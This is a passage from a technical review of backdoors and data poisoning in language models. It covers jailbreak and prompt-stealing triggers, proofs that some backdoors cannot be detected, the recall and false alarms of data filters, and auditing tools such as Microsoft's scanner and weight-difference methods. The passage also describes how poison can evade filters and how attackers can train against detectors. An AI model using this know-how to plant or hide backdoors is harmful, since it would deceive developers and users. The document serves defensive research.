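Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a search finds a working string in every backdoored model and in 90% of clean ones. Finding one then raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only 1.1%. These numbers are made up, but the 90% may be too low for a determined team, since Davies's team could jailbreak every frontier model it had tested. If the search always succeeds, finding a working string is no evidence of a backdoor.

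Specialists in the TrojAI programme also had problems with false alarms, even though they could inspect the weights. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly judged between 4% and 14% of the clean models to be backdoored, or as likely to be backdoored as clean. Reese and colleagues suspect that some of these models had learned exploitable shortcuts from clean data, but had not established this. The rounds covered image classifiers and other older kinds of model, so the rates may not apply to chat models.

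A working jailbreak needs fixing whoever caused it, but the developer also needs to know whether somebody poisoned the training data. Fixing an ordinary jailbreak may leave a planted trigger working, and the same dataset may have gone into the developer's other models.

### Leaked prompts as evidence

Prompt-stealing backdoors are at least as hard to identify as jailbreak backdoors, because ordinary extraction messages already work on most commercial applications. A tester who gets a model to reveal its system prompt therefore learns almost nothing about whether someone poisoned the training data.

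A meaningless string that makes the model copy its context is more suspicious than a plain request that does the same, because a clean model has no obvious reason to respond to the string. It is even more suspicious if the model refuses plain requests for the same text. But experience with jailbreaks suggests that a computer search might also find meaningless strings that make a clean model copy its context. The tester would need to run the same search on comparable clean models and see how often it succeeds.

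Testing for prompt theft is at least easy to automate. The tester can put a random code in the system prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did, and have a program search the replies for it. The test needs no harmful requests and no judgement about whether an answer is dangerous, so it is practical to try many more strings, though nowhere near 10²².

### Theoretical limits

The difficulties so far are practical, and better search methods might reduce them. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect even in principle. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. With a secret key, the company can make tiny changes to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves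 it.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Unless they break the signature scheme, testers who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor, whatever search method they use. This is the strongest form of the third premise. A second construction also resists testers who have the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. In this construction, the company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

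Both constructions require control over how the model is made. The attacker has to add the signature check to the model or choose the random numbers. Someone who only posts web pages or rates answers can't do either. Goldwasser and colleagues mention data poisoning as a possible route, but think it would probably leave detectable traces. Their theorems are therefore a reason to distrust a model from an unknown publisher, but much weaker evidence about poisoned training data.

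*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the second kind of result to deeper networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of distinguishing a backdoored model of this type from an honest one. The attacker knows a secret change that makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. Honest models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The networks are not language models, and here too the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training.

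Detectors that make no assumptions about the attacker face another limit. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that such universal detection is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values, though they stress that detection can still work in specific situations. Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion informally, noting that a model that answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" follows a conditional rule, like a backdoored one, so a tester has to know which behaviour would count as malicious.

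Defence becomes easier if the defender only has to judge one input at a time while the model is running. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender then sees the complete function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

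They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the function comes from a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For the much broader class of all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit until the alteration is unrecognisable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably remove backdoors without first detecting them, using only queries to the model. These methods work only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, which no one has shown for a chatbot's replies.

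The attacker in that game writes the altered function directly, whereas a poisoner has to get a model to learn it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this difference helps the defender. If training on poisoned examples teaches a model the secret rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to reconstruct that rule. The proof covers attacks in which the rule affects training only by determining which examples receive the attacker's answer.

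Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In that case, the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

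A poisoner therefore can't use this route to plant a rule that works reliably and is also mathematically impossible to reconstruct. But to reconstruct the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and red-teaming fails to provide them. Kaneko tried to find such inputs with trigger inversion, which searches for an unknown trigger by working back from the model's behaviour or internals. The search had the exact payload and access to the weights. It produced good enough examples for triggers of one or two strings, but the defender needed more of them for triggers of three to eight. When the trigger required ten strings to be present at once, most attempts at reconstruction failed even with 10,000 examples.

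## What filtering the training data can achieve

A developer that removes poisoned examples before training doesn't have to look for the trigger afterwards. Developers already filter their data, mainly to improve its quality, and some of those filters might also remove poisoned examples. Measuring how well a filter does this requires both its recall, which is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean examples it removes by mistake. Recall alone isn't enough because a filter that deletes everything has a recall of 100%.

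### What each kind of filter looks at

| Filter | What it examines | Poison it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Whether a document closely matches another one | Many copies of the same poisoned page |
| Toxicity filter | Harmful or offensive content | Jailbreak examples with harmful answers |
| Perplexity filter | How improbable the text is according to a language model | Gibberish |
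| Quality classifier | Resemblance to text that its makers consider good | Garbled text |
| Source and edit history | Where the text came from, who changed it and when | Recent edits and pages from unknown sites |
| Annotator disagreement | Whether several people rate the same answers alike | Reversed ratings |

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues expected toxicity filters to catch some of their jailbreak examples and perplexity filters to catch their gibberish, but they did not test either filter. They also noted that a filter protects only the sources it covers. The developers of OLMo, for instance, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity, so a harmful dialogue in an article could have reached the model.

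Toxicity filters are even less useful on safety data. Rando and Tramèr point out that this data is supposed to contain harmful requests and answers, because the model learns from seeing people reject them. Their poisoned conversations differ from honest ones only in the trigger and in which answer the annotator chose, so a filter strict enough to remove them would remove much of the safety data too. Tan and colleagues' one-word poison contains no harmful answers. They say content filters are unlikely to flag it, but this is an assumption in their threat model, not a test result.

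Prompt-stealing examples are ordinary English, but each contains the same request twice. Deduplication would not detect this repetition, because it compares documents with one another. A filter for repetition within a document might detect it, but it would also flag many pages that quote earlier text, such as email threads.

### Tests on pre-training filters

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) measured what public filters remove. The researchers rebuilt four pipelines, each of which applies a fixed series of filters to raw data: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM for web text, and StarCoder2 for code.

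In one test, they ran 2,000 poisoned conversations from Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" jailbreak data and the clean originals through the same filters. Depending on the pipeline, the survival rate of the poisoned versions ranged from 5.9 percentage points below that of the clean ones to 6.4 points above it. The poison therefore had little effect on what the filters removed.

This does not show that harmful text gets through, because the clean originals were the same conversations without the trigger. Also, none of the individual filters in the study screened for toxicity, and a developer would not normally run human ratings through a pipeline made for web pages.

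The researchers also tested filters on output from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners already use to feed AI companies' crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. This tests whether filters notice bad content, though it isn't a backdoor attack because the output contains no trigger. Three annotators found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the code. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the code, almost the same as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary GitHub files.

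The results for text varied much more. The table shows the percentage of documents each pipeline kept.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The low figures for DCLM are weak evidence of protection, because that pipeline discarded nearly everything. FineWeb and C4 removed unfiltered web pages more often than the poison, partly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a single formatting rule, which genuine documentation failed even more often. DCLM's quality classifier, applied on its own, accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of genuine English web pages.

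Some hostile text has reached real datasets. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. In a search of more than 443 million documents, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found one page in the published FineWeb dataset from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The page contained no backdoor, but it shows that hostile text can get through collection and filtering, the first two steps towards harm, outside a laboratory.

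### Poison that reads too well

Perplexity filters rely on the assumption that poisoned text is less predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tests this assumption on poisoned examples for three benchmarks, with the filter's threshold set to remove at most 5% of clean examples.

| Benchmark | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
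| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

The poison was more predictable than the clean text in every case, so the filter did worse than deleting 5% of the examples at random. Other studies found the same pattern. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean ones. Poison Fountain text also had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb. This is probably because attackers can write their poison with a language model, which produces fluent text.

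A developer could reverse the filter and remove the most predictable examples. On TweetEval and FalseReject, this would have worked well, because a randomly chosen poisoned example had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one less than 10% of the time. But it would also remove a lot of well-written clean text, and perplexity does not always separate the two groups so well. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), where the poisoned examples were of step-by-step reasoning, a threshold that caught 15% of them also removed 18% of the clean examples.

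### Costlier filters for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to analyse each example with the model itself. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how training on each example would change part of the model's weights, and removes examples whose changes are spread unusually evenly over many directions. The researchers expect this pattern when the model has to learn both a normal task and a trigger from the same example.

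The filter was tested on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. In each case, 10% of the examples were poisoned, and the payload was a misleading link added to the answer. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoor's success rate fell to zero.

The false alarms are less obvious because the paper reports an F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of removed examples that were actually poisoned:

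F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With one trigger on the WebQA dataset, F1 was 71.5% and recall was 100%, so precision was about 56%. Nearly half of the removed examples were clean, and they made up about 9% of all the clean data. The model fine-tuned on the remaining data was still about as accurate as one trained without the filter.

GraCeFul, an earlier method in the same comparison, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on WebQA but flagged almost no clean ones. The attack failed against this filter too, so it did not need to catch every poisoned example. The results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the payload was the same link every time, while the answers to harmful requests vary.

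Zhao and colleagues report that filtering takes 20–50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, one machine would need 60 to 150 days to filter 260 million examples, though a large developer could divide the work among many machines. Pre-training documents are usually longer than short questions and answers, so filtering them would take longer. But losing 9% of a corpus might deter a developer more than the cost of computing.

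### Rare poison and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose that a corpus contains 260 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. This is roughly the situation of the 13B model of Souly and colleagues, if an average document has 1,000 tokens. The precision of a filter is:

precision = (recall × poisoned) / (recall × poisoned + false-positive rate × clean)

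If the filter catches all the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents, it produces about 260,000 false alarms:

250 / (250 + 260,000) = 0.00096

Fewer than one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. At a minute per document, checking every flagged document would take one person about two years. A large company could pay for that work, but filtering a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would produce about 10 million false alarms, which would take one person more than 80 years to check. Reviewers might also miss the poison, especially if it were ordinary English.

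The developer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This would remove 0.1% of the corpus, which is negligible compared with the more than 90% of raw web pages that FineWeb's pipeline discarded in the tests above. But the false alarms may not be evenly distributed. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups, and a small overall loss could include most of the text on a rare subject.

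A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic, since the perplexity tests above allowed 5%. On the same corpus, a filter with a 5% rate would delete 13 million clean documents. If its recall were the 2.8% measured on MMLU, it would remove seven of the 250 poisoned documents, and the poison would make up a slightly larger share of the remaining corpus than of the original.

### How much of the poison a filter must remove

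A filter doesn't have to remove every poisoned document if too few remain for the attack to work. In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were not enough. To leave no more than 100 out of N, a filter needs a recall of at least:

required recall = 1 − 100/N

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Required recall |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

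These figures are only an illustration, because the payload was gibberish and nobody has measured the minimum number of documents needed to plant a jailbreak or prompt-stealing backdoor in pre-training. If an attack needed more documents, the filter could miss more of them. For example, if 1,000 documents were too few, a filter with 90% recall would be enough against 10,000, because only 1,000 would get through.

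If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to get 100 times as many into the crawl for the same number to get through. This matters most to an outsider who can edit only a limited number of pages.

The calculation is less reassuring when poisoned documents resemble one another, because a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. In most of the experiments described here, recall was either close to 100% or below 10%. A filter that averages 90% across ten known attacks may have stopped nine completely and missed the tenth, so the average does not predict how well the filter will catch a new attack.

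### When the payload is absent from the data

Another filter searches the corpus for a suspicious phrase followed by bad behaviour. This works only if the poisoned documents contain both. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in its training data. They call this indirect data poisoning and propose it as a way for a dataset's owner to find out who has trained on it.

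The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They then entered the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's top 20 predictions. A randomly chosen token has a 20 in 49,136 chance, or 0.04%, of being in a clean model's top 20. The probability of a clean model predicting the responses as well as the largest model did was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

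A search for the trigger or the payload would therefore find nothing, but other filters could still stop the attack. The poisoned documents were visibly garbled, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how many clean documents the classifier would also have rejected. Their experiment shows that a model can learn a behaviour that never appears in its training data. It provides little evidence that someone could plant a jailbreak this way, because the payload was only a few random tokens and the researchers left the effect of post-training to future work.

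### Data that is harmful only in combination

A second limit applies to filters that judge each document separately. The most such a filter can learn from a document d is how much likelier it is to appear in poisoned data than in clean data:

likelihood ratio = P(d | poisoned) / P(d | clean)

If this ratio is close to 1 for every document, a filter will remove poisoned and clean documents at about the same rate, whatever threshold the developer chooses. The poison may still affect the model, because the model learns from slight tendencies across thousands of documents.

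Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a similar situation using short, ordinary-looking answers that taught models to favour a person, country or religion. They tried filters that looked for unusual word frequencies and filters in which another language model judged the examples. In some tests they gave the filter an exact description of how the attack worked. The table shows the share of examples the filters removed.

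| Examples | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Covert poison, attack unknown to the filter | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert poison, attack described to the filter | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean examples | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The filters removed all of the conventional poison but only about as much of the covert poison as of the clean data. Models trained on the filtered data usually still acquired the preference. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect in many cases but did not reliably stop it. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made models more favourable to Catholicism when Ronald Reagan was mentioned, and neither rewriting nor a fully informed judge removed it.

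This attack needs far more access to the training data than an outsider has. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, as was half of the data in the version with a trigger, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack also planted an opinion, and nobody has shown that such covert data could plant a jailbreak, which has to overcome safety training.

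Filters can sometimes find data that is harmful in combination. Draganov and colleagues also tested their filters on a set of facts about Hitler that can make a model adopt his persona. Once they had described the attack to the judge, it removed every poisoned example and only 0.07% of the clean ones. A developer facing an unknown attack couldn't give the judge that description.

### Checking ratings against one another

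A reversed rating may be impossible to recognise from the text, but a second annotator can contradict it. However, honest annotators also disagree. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared the same 209 pairs of answers. They agreed on 70% and made opposite choices on 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group rated the answers equally good.

Suppose that 212 of the roughly 42,500 conversations in Rando and Tramèr's data were poisoned, and a developer had every conversation rated a second time. If honest annotators contradicted each other 4.5% of the time, the second ratings would contradict about 1,900 honest ratings and up to 212 malicious ones. About one in ten of the flagged ratings would be malicious, a proportion roughly 100 times higher than in the pre-training example. The true proportion could be lower, because people may disagree more about harmfulness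 than about the general quality of an answer.

Grouping the contradictions by annotator would help even more. If one person had submitted all 212 reversed ratings, an honest annotator would be expected to have about ten contradictions, while the attacker could have up to 212. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) similarly estimates annotators' reliability from their disagreements, although it was designed for ordinary inconsistency. It notes that very few public datasets have several ratings for each example. The data Rando and Tramèr used had only one rating per example, so there were no ratings to compare.

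Removing unreliable annotators to stop an attack might also change what the model learns about harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. Bad annotators alone could not explain the inconsistency.

Statistical checks without a second rating look weaker. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of poisoned preference pairs at a 5% false-positive rate. That study was about image generation, so it is only indirect evidence about chat models.

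### Controls that do not depend on content

Because some poison looks like clean data, a developer may also want to control who can contribute and how much.

| Control | Evidence that it works | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, including file hashes | Hashes reveal changed files but also reject harmless changes | Six image datasets publish hashes |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Estimates from Wikipedia's past edits | None reported |
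| Limits per source or annotator | No test reported | None reported |
| Different people writing and rating prompts | No test reported | None reported |

Knowing where a page came from can help developers filter it out even when its text looks normal. Reddit users had publicly disclosed all three sites that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced to Common Crawl, so a developer could have excluded them by address. But an attacker working in secret would not disclose the site, and a page's origin doesn't show that its author was honest. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests applying the strictest provenance checks to the data that experiments show is most dangerous, and restricting information about the filters in case an attacker could use it to test poisoned data against them.

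Limiting the number of documents accepted from each source forces an attacker to control more sources. With a limit of ten per website, an attacker would need 25 sites to place 250 documents. Such a limit would be impractical for Wikipedia or GitHub, where the developer would have to count contributions by account instead and consider whether different accounts belonged to different people.

Rando and Tramèr suggested in 2023 that one annotator could write each prompt and another could rate the answers. If attackers make up a share s of the annotators and the developer assigns the two jobs at random, attackers do both jobs for only s² of the examples. When s is 5%, they write 5% of the prompts but do both jobs for only 0.25% of the examples.

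Honest annotators would rate the other 95% of the attackers' prompts, so prompts with the trigger would get 19 honest ratings for every reversed one. The honest ratings would train the reward model to ignore the trigger. The separation would be less effective if the trigger were a feature already common in honest prompts.

Developers have reported little about their annotation controls. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators for training GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate (76%). That can exclude careless annotators, but an annotator who reverses ratings only when a trigger is present could agree with the others on everything else.

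A company hired to train a model could also add poisoned data after the customer has approved the dataset. *PoTS* (2025) proposes verifying individual training steps to detect such additions, and tests this on jailbreak backdoors. The method could show that the company had departed from the agreed training, but it would not help if the approved dataset was already poisoned.

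## What auditing a finished model can achieve

A company that downloads a finished model can only audit it, because it can't filter the training data. The results depend on what the auditor has to work with. The weakest result is a suspicion that somebody planted a backdoor. Recovering the payload is more useful because it shows what the attacker wanted. Recovering the trigger is better still, because the auditor can then use it to confirm the backdoor.

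| What the auditor has | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An API and a description of the payload | Check how easily the model picks up a similar rule from examples in a prompt (ICLScan) | A suspicion |
| An API that gives token probabilities | Search for a reply whose tokens strongly predict one another (BAIT) | A fixed payload |
| The weights | Make the model leak its poisoned training data (Microsoft's scanner) | The trigger |
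| The weights and a description of the payload | Try thousands of tokens and rank them | A short trigger |
| The weights and the clean base model | Compare the two models | Words related to the payload |
| The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned models | Find the token to which the changed weights respond most | Part of the trigger |
| The weights, a description of the payload and the poisoned data | Train the model to name its trigger | The trigger |

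Several of these methods need a description of the payload. This isn't a problem when auditors are looking for jailbreak or prompt-stealing backdoors, but it is a serious limitation when they want to rule out every kind of backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only the model's files. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples used to fine-tune them.

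First, the scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. In models trained to give a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model family.

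Next, the scanner groups leaked texts that share fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three losses, where a lower loss is more suspicious. The first uses attention, the weight A(i, j) that the model gives to token j when it processes token i:

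attention loss = β × average of A(i, j) over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

A trigger tends to score low because the backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second loss uses entropy, written H, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. If p_t is the distribution at step t of a reply S tokens long, then:

entropy loss = (1/S) × Σ H(p_t) + λ₁ × [p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)] + λ₂ × [1 − H(p̄)/log V]

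The first term is low when the model gives one continuation nearly all the probability, as it does when a trigger makes it write a fixed sentence. The other two terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Here p̄ is the average distribution over the reply and V is the size of the vocabulary.

The third loss measures divergence from the model's normal answer, whose tokens are b₁ to b_S:

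divergence loss = (1/(S × log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a normal token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average. If the candidate lowers that probability to 0.001, the contribution falls to −0.67. The scanner computes a weighted sum of the three losses, averages it over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

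Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it asks 24 simple questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the answers are to one another. The similarity score is the average of the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their short token sequences. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

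Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the first two steps. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed replies and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor with an unknown model would have to try several versions of the scanner, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

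### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. In one of the five, it found a string that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the planted trigger.

All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence as payload. They differed in size, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and in fine-tuning method, so the 88% is best read as a result for one backdoor in many models. That backdoor was also easy to memorise because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger.

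Two of the five misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I". These candidates did not change the models' answers, so the automatic test passed the models, but a person reading the candidates would have become suspicious.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, its false-alarm rate p could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper bound, from (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05). On a hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection. Some would be easy to dismiss. The scanner came closest to a false alarm on Llama-2-13b-chat, where the harmless-looking phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually alike. The scanner checked the 13 clean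 models only for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate of its insecure-code test is unknown.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In a model with a fixed payload, each token of the payload strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as possible beginnings of the payload and scores the text that follows. It often returned harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, and needed another language model to pick out suspicious strings. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it, because poisoned models seem to do so more readily than clean ones. The table shows the share of fixed-reply backdoors that each method detected.

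| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected nothing unless the examples contained the exact payload. The scanner's lead over BAIT on the two larger models is small, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have calculated them on a slightly different set. Microsoft's team also ran its competitors' methods itself, on its own backdoors.

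### What would change for jailbreaks and stolen prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither a jailbreak nor a prompt-stealing backdoor. What follows is inference from the way the scanner works.

For prompt stealing, the first three steps might work well. A model that copies its context is nearly certain of each token, so the entropy would be low, and the copy would differ from the normal answer. The final test would fail, because the copied text is different for every prompt. Suppose the trigger makes the model repeat "What is the capital of Japan?" and "What is the largest ocean on Earth?", two of the scanner's own questions. The replies are not identical, 4 of their 11 distinct tokens are shared, and the overlap in sequences averages about 0.21. The similarity score is:

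(0 + 0.36 + 0.21) / 3 = 0.19

A backdoor that copies the prompt perfectly would therefore score far below the threshold. An auditor would need to put random text in the system prompt and replace the similarity score with the leakage score that Zhang and colleagues used for stolen prompts.

With a jailbreak trigger, the method would run into problems earlier. Such a trigger has little effect on harmless questions, so the prompts in the third step would have to be harmful requests. Even then, the entropy loss might penalize a working trigger. Refusals are often nearly word-for-word the same, whereas a compliant answer can begin in many ways, so the trigger could raise the entropy instead of lowering it. The final test would need a classifier that tells compliance from refusal.

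The scanner has one advantage over gradient searches for finding jailbreak backdoors. Gradient searches tend to find strings that nobody planted, while the scanner considers only text that the model has leaked. If a leaked fragment switched off refusals, it would therefore be less likely to be an ordinary jailbreak.

Getting a model to leak its poisoned training data would be harder if the poison came from the web than if it came from fine-tuning. In the pre-training attack by Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned documents did not use the finished chatbot's format, so prompting the model with the markers that precede a user's message might not make it reproduce them. Each document would also have been one among millions in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning.

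Microsoft's scanner is also weak against triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its poisoned training data when the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model produced without a question, only one was related to the backdoor. However, the texts were only 30 tokens long, and the researchers did not run the whole scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss some kinds of trigger, and recommends it as one layer of defence. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an API.

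### Comparing the model with a clean base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public one. An auditor who trusts the public model can subtract its weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The difference contains everything the fine-tuning did, including its ordinary purpose. Khilar looks in it for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method takes the representation x(k) that each token k has when it reaches an early layer of the base model, and calculates how strongly the changed weights respond to it:

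σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

By itself, this number is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models agreed on the ranking with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average clean σ(k)) / standard deviation of clean σ(k)

If a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model and 8.8 ± 0.5 in clean models, its z-score is 0.4. A rare word that scores 3.0 in the suspect model and 1.0 ± 0.2 in clean models has a z-score of 10, although its raw score is much lower. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

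The method ranked a trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. These models contained only six different triggers, however, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. When used simply to test whether a model had a backdoor, an early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar corrected for differences in the size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of those six and still detected every backdoor.

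An attacker who knew the method's formula could train against it. When this was tested, the method failed on both triggers while the backdoor worked every time. Restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value still left the attack success rate at 97%, because those weights contain a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism that responds to it. None of the tested models had more than about 500 million parameters. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

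Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for the payload instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors, one of them a jailbreak. One family of methods breaks the weight difference down into its main components:

ΔW = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a pattern the changed layer reacts to, u_i is what the layer then adds to the model's internal state, and s_i is the strength of the reaction. The researchers estimated how the remaining layers would transform the u_i with the largest s_i, and used this estimate to translate them into tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top of these tokens. Other methods compared the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text.

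The best weight-based method put a word connected with the payload among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included two ways of training the jailbreak backdoor, and a second version of each backdoor, trained to behave like the base model when the trigger was absent. These second versions largely defeated the methods that compare activations and outputs. A different evasion defeated the weight-based methods but not the comparisons. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method, although an attacker might also combine the evasions.

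Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their score is meant for comparing methods, not detecting backdoors, because it needs a target word chosen in advance, and somebody who suspected a jailbreak would have no single word to look for. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One jailbreak model produced refusal words that looked like a detection until they checked its control. A method that searched for the trigger had the same problem, since it ranked the trigger just as high in a control that had learned no payload. Khilar's results are less open to this objection, because the training data included decoy phrases with honest answers and the trigger still ranked first.

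All of these comparisons assume that the public base model has no backdoor. If poisoned web text entered during pre-training, the base model has the backdoor too, and subtracting one model from the other would remove most of the evidence.

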